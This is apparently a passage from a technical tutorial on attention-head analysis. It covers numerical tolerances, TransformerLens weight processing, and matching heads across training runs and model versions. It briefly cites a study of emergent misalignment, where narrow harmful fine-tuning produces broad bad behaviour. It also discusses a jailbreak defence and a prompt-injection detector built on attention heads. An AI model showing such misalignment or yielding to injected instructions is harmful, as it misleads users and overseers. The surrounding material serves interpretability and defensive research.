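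You can test whether parallel recording mixes up prompts by recording several different prompts in parallel and then again one at a time. The two recordings of each prompt should agree up to rounding. If a prompt's parallel recording matches another prompt's separate recording much better than its own, the recordings were probably mixed up.

### Weight processing in TransformerLens

A changed default can alter recorded numbers without any bug. One example is the weight processing that TransformerLens 3 no longer does on loading (section 2). According to the TransformerLens documentation, `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores four changes, which make a model easier to analyse and preserve its predictions:

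- **`fold_ln`** concerns the normalisation before each attention block and MLP. After rescaling a vector, normalisation multiplies each component by a learned number and may add another. This option moves those learned numbers into the matrices that read the result.
- **`center_writing_weights`** makes each component of the model write vectors whose entries average zero. In GPT-2, the next normalisation subtracts the average anyway, so this doesn't affect later computations. Llama's type of normalisation doesn't subtract the average, so the change would not be valid there.
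- **`center_unembed`** subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary from every logit at a position. The softmax ignores such a shift.
- **`fold_value_biases`** moves the constant that some models add to every value vector into the bias of the attention output. Since the weights in each row sum to one, this constant contributes the same amount whatever the pattern.

A fifth option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices`, is off by default. It can change queries and keys individually while preserving their dot products.

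Comparing the same GPT-2 model with and without the four default changes gives this result:

| Recorded quantity | Effect of processing |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys, scores and patterns | Same up to rounding |
| Output of the normalisation | Lacks the learned scale and shift |
| Values and their weighted mix | Lack the value bias |
| Per-head output | Lacks its share of the value bias and averages zero |
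| Residual stream | Averages zero at every position |
| Logits | All shifted by the same amount at each position |
| Probabilities and logit differences | Same up to rounding |

Scores that use only the pattern, such as the previous-token and induction scores, therefore don't depend on this setting. Value-weighted patterns depend on it in models with value biases, because they use the length of the value vector.

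Processing the weights also changes the effect of zero ablation. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on two tokens whose values are 2 and 4, and the model adds a bias of 10 to every value. Without processing, the head's mixed value is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 14 = 13.5. After processing it is 3.5, because the 10 has moved to the output bias of the whole attention block. The model's predictions are the same, but setting the head to zero removes 13.5 in one case and 3.5 in the other. Mean ablation avoids the problem, because the bias is part of both the head's output and the average that replaces it.

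For a head's direct contribution to a logit (section 6), the difference comes from the learned scale of the final normalisation. The processed unembedding matrix already includes this scale, but with the original weights you have to multiply the head's output by it before taking the dot product. Leaving it out can change which heads seem most important. Weights are best processed in float32, because storing the product of two bfloat16 numbers in bfloat16 adds a new rounding error to each weight.

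### Setting a tolerance

To decide whether two measurements really disagree, you need to know how much rounding alone can make them differ. The procedure below uses eager attention in float32 as a reference. Converting a bfloat16 model to float32 makes the computation more precise without changing the model's weights, because float32 can represent every bfloat16 number exactly.

The example computes induction scores for GPT-2, with the prompts `x`, the block length `n` and the function `stripe` from section 5:

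```python
def load(dtype):
    return AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
        name, attn_implementation="eager", dtype=dtype).to("cuda")

def scores(model, x, batch):
    parts = []
    with torch.no_grad():
        for part in x.split(batch):
            A = model(part, output_attentions=True).attentions
            parts.append(torch.cat(
                [stripe(a.float(), n - 1, n + 1) for a in A]))
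    return torch.stack(parts).mean(dim=0)        # one score per head

torch.set_float32_matmul_precision("highest")
x = x.to("cuda")
ref = scores(load(torch.float32), x, batch=1)

model = load(torch.bfloat16)
runs = torch.stack([scores(model, x, b) for b in (1, 1, 4, 5, 10, 20)])
assert torch.equal(runs[0], runs[1])
tol = 2 * (runs - ref).abs().max(dim=0).values
```

1. **Compute the reference.** The call to `set_float32_matmul_precision` matters because PyTorch can be set to speed up float32 multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs by using fewer significant bits. Running one unpadded prompt at a time rules out padding errors as well.
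2. **Repeat a run without changing anything.** The two runs with a batch size of 1 should be identical. If they aren't, look for dropout, a leftover hook or an operation whose order of addition varies from run to run. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) notes that such operations are uncommon in the forward pass of modern language models.
3. **Vary something that shouldn't matter.** Here it is the batch size. All the sizes divide the 20 prompts evenly, so each prompt has the same influence on the average. Khatri's finding that each batch size brings its own errors means that a few sizes give a useful sample. If you plan to use other GPUs or kernels, include runs with those too.
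4. **Set the tolerance.** For each head, take the largest deviation from the reference and double it. If every run stays within 0.002 of the reference, two runs can differ from each other by at most 0.004. New runs can exceed the largest deviation you happened to see, so a few more runs make the limit more reliable.
5. **Check the ranking.** Compare the heads you would select in each run:

```python
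top = set(ref.topk(10).indices.tolist())
kept = [len(top & set(r.topk(10).indices.tolist())) for r in runs]
```

If `kept` is 10 for every run, the selection was the same each time. If it isn't, the scores around the cutoff can show whether the heads there are too close to rank. With a tolerance of 0.004, heads with scores of 0.213 and 0.211 have no reliable order, so a cutoff between them is arbitrary. GPT-2's induction heads don't have this problem, because they score far above the rest. A rank correlation over all heads is a less useful check, since it can be close to 1 even if two heads at the cutoff swap places.

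This tolerance covers only numerical variation, so it should be considered alongside the sampling error from section 7. If the standard error across prompts is 0.03, a numerical difference of 0.002 hardly matters. But when you compare two library versions on the same prompts, the sampling error largely cancels, and 0.002 may be the only variation to expect.

If a head's score changes by more than the tolerance after a library update, you can run the float32 reference in both versions. If the references agree, the new version probably uses different kernels or rounds in different places, and you can add it to the runs that set the tolerance. If they disagree, you can compare the patterns layer by layer on one short prompt to find the first layer with a clear difference. Rounding errors are spread over many heads and tokens, while a wrong mask or a missing scale usually shows up in the first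 layer that uses it.

Repeating the measurement requires the token IDs, the exact model version, the number format, the attention backend, the batch size, the type and number of GPUs, the library versions and details of any processing applied to the weights. Publishing the reference scores with these settings lets others check their own set-up before they interpret a difference in scores.

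## Comparing heads across training runs and model versions

Head 5.1 is one of the five induction heads of GPT-2 small (see section 5). If you trained the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed, head 5.1 of the new model would most likely do something else. A head's number only identifies where its weights are stored. To compare heads between two models, you first have to work out which heads correspond.

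### Why the numbers are arbitrary

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write this out for one layer:

output = Σₕ Aₕ X W_V,ₕ W_O,ₕ

X contains the residual-stream vectors, and Aₕ is the pattern that head h computes with its own W_Q and W_K. If heads 1 and 7 exchange all four matrices, the same terms are added in a different order, so the output doesn't change, apart from rounding. The same is true for any of the 479,001,600 ways to order 12 heads.

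Training does not favour any particular ordering of the heads within a layer, because they all start with random weights drawn from the same distribution. Even if a role always forms in the same 12-head layer, it therefore has only a 1 in 12 chance of having the same head number in two runs.

Moving a head to another layer would normally change the model, because the head would read a different residual stream. In models with grouped-query attention, query heads that share a key head must stay together, so you can only reorder heads within a group or move whole groups.

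### Matching heads by their patterns

Attention patterns are convenient for matching because, unlike residual-stream vectors, their entries have the same meaning in every run (see section 1). Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used patterns to measure how reliably a head reappears when someone trains the model again. They pick one run as the anchor and score each of its heads in four steps:

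1. **Compare two heads on one prompt.** Flatten each n × n pattern into a list of n² numbers and calculate the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
2. **Average over the prompts.** This gives one similarity for each pair of heads.
3. **Find the best match.** Compare the anchor head with every head in the same layer of another run, and keep the highest average.
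4. **Average over the other runs.** The result is the head's stability.

As a formula, with N runs:

stability(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ over other runs of max over g of mean over p of cos(Aₕ(p), A_g(p))

Suppose a layer has three heads. The anchor head has average similarities of 0.62, 0.91 and 0.55 with the heads of a second run, and 0.70, 0.66 and 0.83 with those of a third. Its best matches score 0.91 and 0.83, so its stability is their mean, 0.87. The matching heads have different index numbers in the two runs, which doesn't affect the score.

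### What 1,210 models showed

Bali and colleagues trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style model. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and used either the Adam or AdamW optimiser. The team trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two were 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, one per optimiser, with 5 runs each on 9 billion tokens of a different dataset. For most measurements, the team used 100 short prompts written by ChatGPT.

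In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and was higher again near the end. Across the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. However, the 12-layer models also differed from the others in their data, training length, tokenizer and number of runs, so comparing them with the others doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

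When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, scores rose slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

The team cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words. Stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers.

Using AdamW instead of Adam clearly raised head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, but only slightly in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Prediction quality hardly changed. The two optimisers differ in how they apply weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of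 the 26 configurations, but the eight 2-layer models provide no evidence, since with only two layers the correlation is always 1 or −1. In the 8-layer models it ranged from −0.84 to −0.03.

In every configuration, the residual stream was more similar between runs than the attention patterns were. Bali and colleagues suggest that this is why models with different heads can produce similar outputs.

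They also zero-ablated each head and measured how much worse the model predicted their prompts. Within a layer, the correlation between a head's stability and this damage was small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers. They concluded that unstable heads matter more in later layers. The evidence for this is weak, because with 8 heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

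### What a high similarity can hide

Best matching lets several heads claim the same partner. Take two heads in run A and two in run B with these similarities:

| | B0 | B1 |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Both heads in A match B0 best, with an average stability of 0.925. If each head in B can have only one partner, the best pairing is A0 with B0 and A1 with B1, which averages 0.675. Using run B as the anchor also lowers the best-matching average to 0.675, because B1 has no good match in A.

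Matching each head to its closest counterpart in another run raises stability scores most for heads that resemble others in their layer. If all eight heads of a layer have nearly the same pattern, any head like them in another run has eight chances of a near-perfect match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers were more alike within their layer than heads in the middle. The low stability of middle layers may therefore partly reflect the variety of their heads.

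The maximum also rises with the number of candidates, as section 7 showed for head scores. Suppose unrelated heads have normally distributed similarities with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best of 8 will score 0.64, the best of 16 will score 0.68, and the best of 64 (every head in a model with 8 layers of 8 heads) will score 0.73. A model with 16 heads per layer can look more stable than one with 8 for this reason alone.

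Large weights influence cosine similarity the most, and attention sinks often receive the largest weights. The rows (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.99, even though the two heads put the rest of their attention on different tokens. Without the first column, the similarity is 0. Flat patterns can also inflate similarity, because two heads that spread their attention evenly have a similarity of 1 on any text. Smaller query weights give smaller scores and thus flatter patterns, so some of the improvement from AdamW could come from heads becoming less selective.

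Prompt length also changes the scale. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree only in the first two rows, so their similarity on an n-token prompt is 2/n. It falls from 0.40 for 5 tokens to 0.04 for 50, although neither head has changed. Part of the sharp fall that Bali and colleagues measured must come from prompt length.

The comparison with the residual stream has a different weakness. Bali and colleagues measured the stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, and it compares a whole layer at once. Even unrelated vectors score well above zero when there are more dimensions than samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline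 depends on the ratio of dimensions to samples. For linear CKA on unrelated random vectors, it is roughly d / (d + m), with d dimensions and m samples. The 8-layer models had 512 dimensions, so 100 samples would give 0.84. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the baseline, and Bali and colleagues used a non-linear version of CKA. The residual stream may well be steadier than the heads, but a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 are not on the same scale.

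#### Adding a chance baseline

Gröger and colleagues studied the same problem with maxima for whole layers, where researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best pair. They showed that this can make deeper models look more alike just because there are more pairs to choose from. Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, search for the maximum again, and repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima, τ, then becomes the new zero:

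calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A head with a similarity of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.90 gets 0.5, and so does a head with a similarity of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.40.

For attention heads, shuffling means comparing a head's pattern on one prompt with the candidates' patterns on another prompt of the same length. This preserves any similarity that depends only on position. A previous-token head produces the same pattern on both prompts, so its calibrated score is about zero even if it has a perfect counterpart. The shuffled baseline therefore tests whether two heads respond to the content of a text in the same way. For positional heads, a model with random weights (see section 7) is a better baseline.

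*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that calibrating a maximum can change a trend. The threshold tends to follow the pair with the highest baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Publishing the raw scores, thresholds and calibrated scores lets readers see where a trend comes from.

#### Matching heads one to one

Bali and colleagues say their procedure makes one-to-one matching unnecessary. It does remove the dependence on head order, but it can't tell you whether the second model has a separate counterpart for each head. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) treats this as an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in a time proportional to the cube of the number of heads. The code below computes both versions, leaving out the first row and column:

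```python
import torch.nn.functional as F
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def similarity(A, B):      # one tensor per prompt: heads × n × n
    total = 0
    for a, b in zip(A, B):
        a = F.normalize(a[:, 1:, 1:].flatten(1).float(), dim=1)
        b = F.normalize(b[:, 1:, 1:].flatten(1).float(), dim=1)
        total = total + a @ b.T
    return total / len(A)

S = similarity(A, B)
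best = S.max(dim=1).values                    # partners may repeat
i, j = linear_sum_assignment(S.numpy(), maximize=True)
paired = S[i, j]                              # each partner used once

chance = torch.stack([similarity(A, B[k:] + B[:k]).max(dim=1).values
                      for k in range(1, len(B))])
```

`chance` pairs each prompt with a different one by rotating the list, so all prompts must have the same number of tokens. If `best` is much higher than `paired`, several heads have the same best match.

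One-to-one matching can also mislead. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that you can split a head into two heads with the same attention pattern, one contributing a share α of the original output and the other 1 − α. If one run has a single strong head and another has two weaker copies, one-to-one matching leaves one copy unmatched.

Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes. The name movers and negative name movers of section 6 both attend to names but have opposite effects, so a match based on patterns could pair them. Some methods from research on merging models also take the output into account. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the activations inside every pair of heads, then finds the best overall assignment. Li and Shen compare the weights W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O for each pair of heads.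 They first have to find the rotation that best aligns the two models' residual streams, which isn't necessary when comparing patterns.

### The same function in different heads

Another model may perform a head's function even if none of its heads closely matches that head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests asking separately whether two heads do the same thing, form at the same point in training, occupy a similar depth, connect to similar heads, and lie in a similar region of weight space. Two heads can match in some of these respects but not others.

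Trott tested when and at what depth previous-token heads form in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. He measured attention to the previous token on English stories, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size. Their location varied; in the 14M model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

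The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size, but any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will be highly correlated. Trott also found higher peaks in larger models. He used the highest-scoring head in each model, and the 410M model has 384 heads while the 14M model has 24, so some of the difference may come from having more heads to choose from.

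*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same split for heads that attend to a word that settles the meaning of the next one, as "marinated" does in "marinated lamb". The strongest such head was in layer 3 in roughly half of the nine 14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In all nine, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The study also tracked one model through training and found what it calls "passing the baton", where disabling one head did the most damage early on and disabling another head in the same layer did more damage later.

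*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes similar handovers in Pythia-160M. Head 4.6 began to work as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 5.9 continued ordered sequences until near the end of training, when it lost this function and head 11.0 took on more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

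Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model's method had changed along with its heads by dividing the two-name task from section 6 into three steps and using path patching to measure how much the model relied on each. The measures stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and larger models used broadly the same steps. One difference is that the larger models use duplicate-token heads for this task, while Pythia-160M doesn't. The evidence for a stable method comes from this one simple task, with one training run per model size.

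Training runs whose heads develop the same functions can still behave differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 of the extra Pythia runs that these studies use. Accuracy was similar across seeds, but the answers to individual questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 at the end of training (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two runs of the 410M model, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers whose loss suddenly jumped during training, so a study of heads should check whether its results depend on them. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the way documents were combined into training sequences, so either could have caused a difference between two runs.

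#### How much a list changes without a new model

Some disagreement between two lists of heads comes from the method that produced them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran an automated circuit search repeatedly on one model, changing only the order in which the search visited the heads in each layer. The resulting circuits varied substantially.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that learns which heads to strengthen or weaken. Repeating this learning with three seeds on five models, with the models' weights fixed, gave selections that shared 71 to 79% of their heads, compared with 20% for random selections. If two training runs shared 75% of their important heads after matching, they would therefore differ no more than these repeated selections did.

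Tied scores can also make two models look more alike than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. Their top ten heads had a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, equivalent to sharing eight. But many heads had exactly the same score, and a fixed rule chose among them. When tied heads were chosen at random instead, the overlap fell sharply. Sorting by score and then by head number inflates the overlap because it favours the same low-numbered heads in both models.

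### Which versions keep their head numbers

A new model version that starts from the old weights normally keeps the old head numbering, but a head with the same number may have a different role.

| New version | Same numbering? | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint of one run | Yes | Roles can move to other heads |
| Fine-tuned model | Yes | Strength of heads, thresholds, a few roles |
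| Quantised model | Yes, unless a tool reorders or removes heads | Small shifts in scores, order of near-ties |
| Distilled model | Depends on the student's starting weights | Often most roles |
| Successor from a new training run | No | Everything |

Most heads keep their roles between neighbouring checkpoints late in training. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits tended to be more stable in larger models, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" could still change considerably late in training. A list of head roles made at one checkpoint therefore needs to be retested at the next one you use.

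**Fine-tuning.** *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers gave the models false statements, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and measured how often the models followed the statement instead of what they had learned in training. The base models did so 65 to 87% of the time, compared with 22 to 37% for the tuned models.

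The heads behind this behaviour mostly stayed the same. The two models in each pair shared eight or nine of their ten most important heads, far more than expected by chance, and only two or three heads per family switched between favouring the statement and favouring memory. In all three families, the connections between components overlapped less than the heads did. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the statement reduced the base models' reliance on it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in late layers had almost no effect. The reduction was smaller in the tuned models, partly because they rarely followed the statement to begin with.

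Pandere and colleagues conclude that tools made for base models should work directly on the tuned versions. Their results support reusing the list of heads as a starting point, but not reusing a threshold, because the same heads had much smaller effects after tuning.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied three models fine-tuned separately from the same base. All three showed emergent misalignment, where training on narrow harmful data leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. Three of the five most important heads had the same numbers in all three models. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with those of the base model reduced the bad behaviour much more than replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers. According to the paper, this overlap is not evidence about models trained from different seeds, since all three models inherited their head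 numbering from the same base.

**Quantisation.** A quantised model stores approximations of the same weights in fewer bits, so head 5.1 in the original model corresponds to head 5.1 in the quantised one. The errors are usually larger than the rounding differences in section 8. If they widen the gap between two attention scores by 0.3, the ratio of the two attention weights rises by 35%. Heads that score far above a threshold should stay above it, but heads close to it may cross. You can check by running both versions on the same token IDs and comparing the head scores, using the numerical tolerance from section 8 to see which changes are due to quantisation. Each bit width and quantisation method needs to be tested separately.

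**Distillation** can mean two procedures. In one, developers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the smaller network starts from random weights, its head numbers don't correspond to the teacher's. If it starts from every second layer of the teacher, its layer 3 began as the teacher's layer 6 (counting from zero), so heads can be matched only after converting the layer numbers. In the other procedure, developers fine-tune an existing model on text that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was made this way from Llama 3.1 8B, so its head numbers correspond to that model's, not to DeepSeek-R1's.

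**Successor releases.** A version number doesn't show whether the developers continued training from the old weights or started from scratch. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses retraining from scratch. To transfer fine-tuning from the old release to the new one, its method first matches the heads of the two releases, then the individual dimensions within each pair of heads.

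You can often find out where a model came from by comparing its weights with the old ones. This function works for models with Llama's module names and compares the query matrices of all heads in a layer:

```python
def weight_match(old, new, layer, heads):
    def q(model):
        W = model.model.layers[layer].self_attn.q_proj.weight
        return F.normalize(W.detach().float().reshape(heads, -1), dim=1)
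    return q(old) @ q(new).T                  # heads × heads
```

If the new model continues from the old weights, the diagonal should be close to 1. Large values away from the diagonal mean that the heads are in a different order, and their positions show each head's new number. For two separate training runs, nearly all values should be close to 0. The one exception is that some quantisation tools rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's function (see section 1), which makes the weights look unrelated even though the patterns still match.

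### When the tokenizer changes

Two models with different tokenizers divide a text differently, so a cell in one pattern may have no counterpart in the other. Suppose one tokenizer splits "the cats sat" into "the", "cats" and "sat", and the other splits it into "the", "cat", "s" and "sat". Two heads that both attend from "sat" mainly to "cats" could have these rows:

- First model: (0.2, 0.7, 0.1)
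- Second model: (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1)

If you add a zero to the first row to make the lengths equal, the cosine similarity is only 0.36. If you instead sum the second model's weights on "cat" and "s", its row becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which is identical to the first. Comparing patterns with the same number of rows can be just as misleading, since two tokenizers may produce the same number of tokens but split the text in different places.

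The solution is to convert both patterns to units that the tokenizers share, usually words. Let M be a table with one row per token and one column per word, containing a 1 where the token belongs to the word. If D is a diagonal matrix with the number of tokens in each word, the word-level pattern is:

A_word = D⁻¹ Mᵀ A M

This adds up the columns and averages the rows, as in section 5. Most tokenizers in the Transformers library can return the character positions of each token (`return_offsets_mapping=True`), which is enough to build M. You can give special tokens such as BOS their own columns, or leave them out of both patterns and report their weight separately. If a token crosses a word boundary, you have to merge the words it touches. This method can't compare heads that join word pieces, because merging hides what they do.

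Another option is to compare heads by function instead of by attention pattern. You can compute an induction score for each model on a repeated sequence of random tokens from its own vocabulary, because the test doesn't need any particular text. A previous-token score on ordinary text is less comparable across models, since "one token back" covers a shorter stretch of text in a model with smaller tokens.

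Fine-tuned models usually keep their base model's tokenizer but may add conversation markers. For a comparison of heads, both models should first get identical token IDs without a chat template. You can then run the tuned model with its template to see how its heads behave in normal use.

### Testing a saved list of heads

The vLLM Hook configuration in section 3 contains 41 pairs such as [6, 9] and [7, 20] for Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, which its detector of prompt injection uses. Ko and colleagues describe such files as specific to one model and one task, but expect developers to share them. Finding the right heads is outside the project's scope. Their example file names the model but doesn't record the exact version of the weights, the prompts behind the list, or how much better these heads were than the next ones. Anyone who wants to use the list with a newer Granite model has to test it:

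1. **Check what the numbers mean.** Compare the number of layers and heads, and use the weights to find out whether the new model continues from the old one. Make sure that both lists count from zero. If the new model comes from a separate training run, search for heads from scratch instead of trying to translate the old numbers.
2. **Measure the noise.** Repeat the original selection on the old model with new prompts, and count how many heads the two lists share.
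3. **Repeat the selection on the new model.** Use the same prompts, scoring method and number of heads, and break ties at random.
4. **Compare both overlaps with chance.** Two random lists of 41 heads out of 1,280 share 1.3 heads on average. All the listed heads lie in 13 layers, so random lists from those 416 heads are a fairer comparison, and they share about 4.
5. **Test the heads in use.** Run the detector on labelled prompts that played no part in the selection. Compare it with detectors that use random heads from the same layers, and set a new threshold even if the list still works.

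Suppose repeating the selection on the old model gives two lists that share 35 of 41 heads. If the new model's list shares 33 with the original, the change is about as large as the noise, and the original list is probably still suitable. If it shares 12, the overlap is well above chance but far below 35, so the new list is the better choice.

The random heads in step 5 need several draws. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) originally used one random set of heads per model as an ablation control. For Pythia 1B, that set gave 36%, while eight further sets averaged 8%. According to the paper, one draw is adequate when the random heads have little effect, but at least five are recommended when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

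The overlap may also be a poor guide to the detector's performance. Several heads may carry the same information, so a new selection can pick different ones even though the old list still works. The same 41 heads can also rank highest again but no longer separate attacks from normal prompts, because fine-tuning has taught the model to ignore injected instructions. A detector should therefore be judged by its results on labelled prompts. A claim about how the model works also requires repeating the ablation tests from section 6 on the new version.
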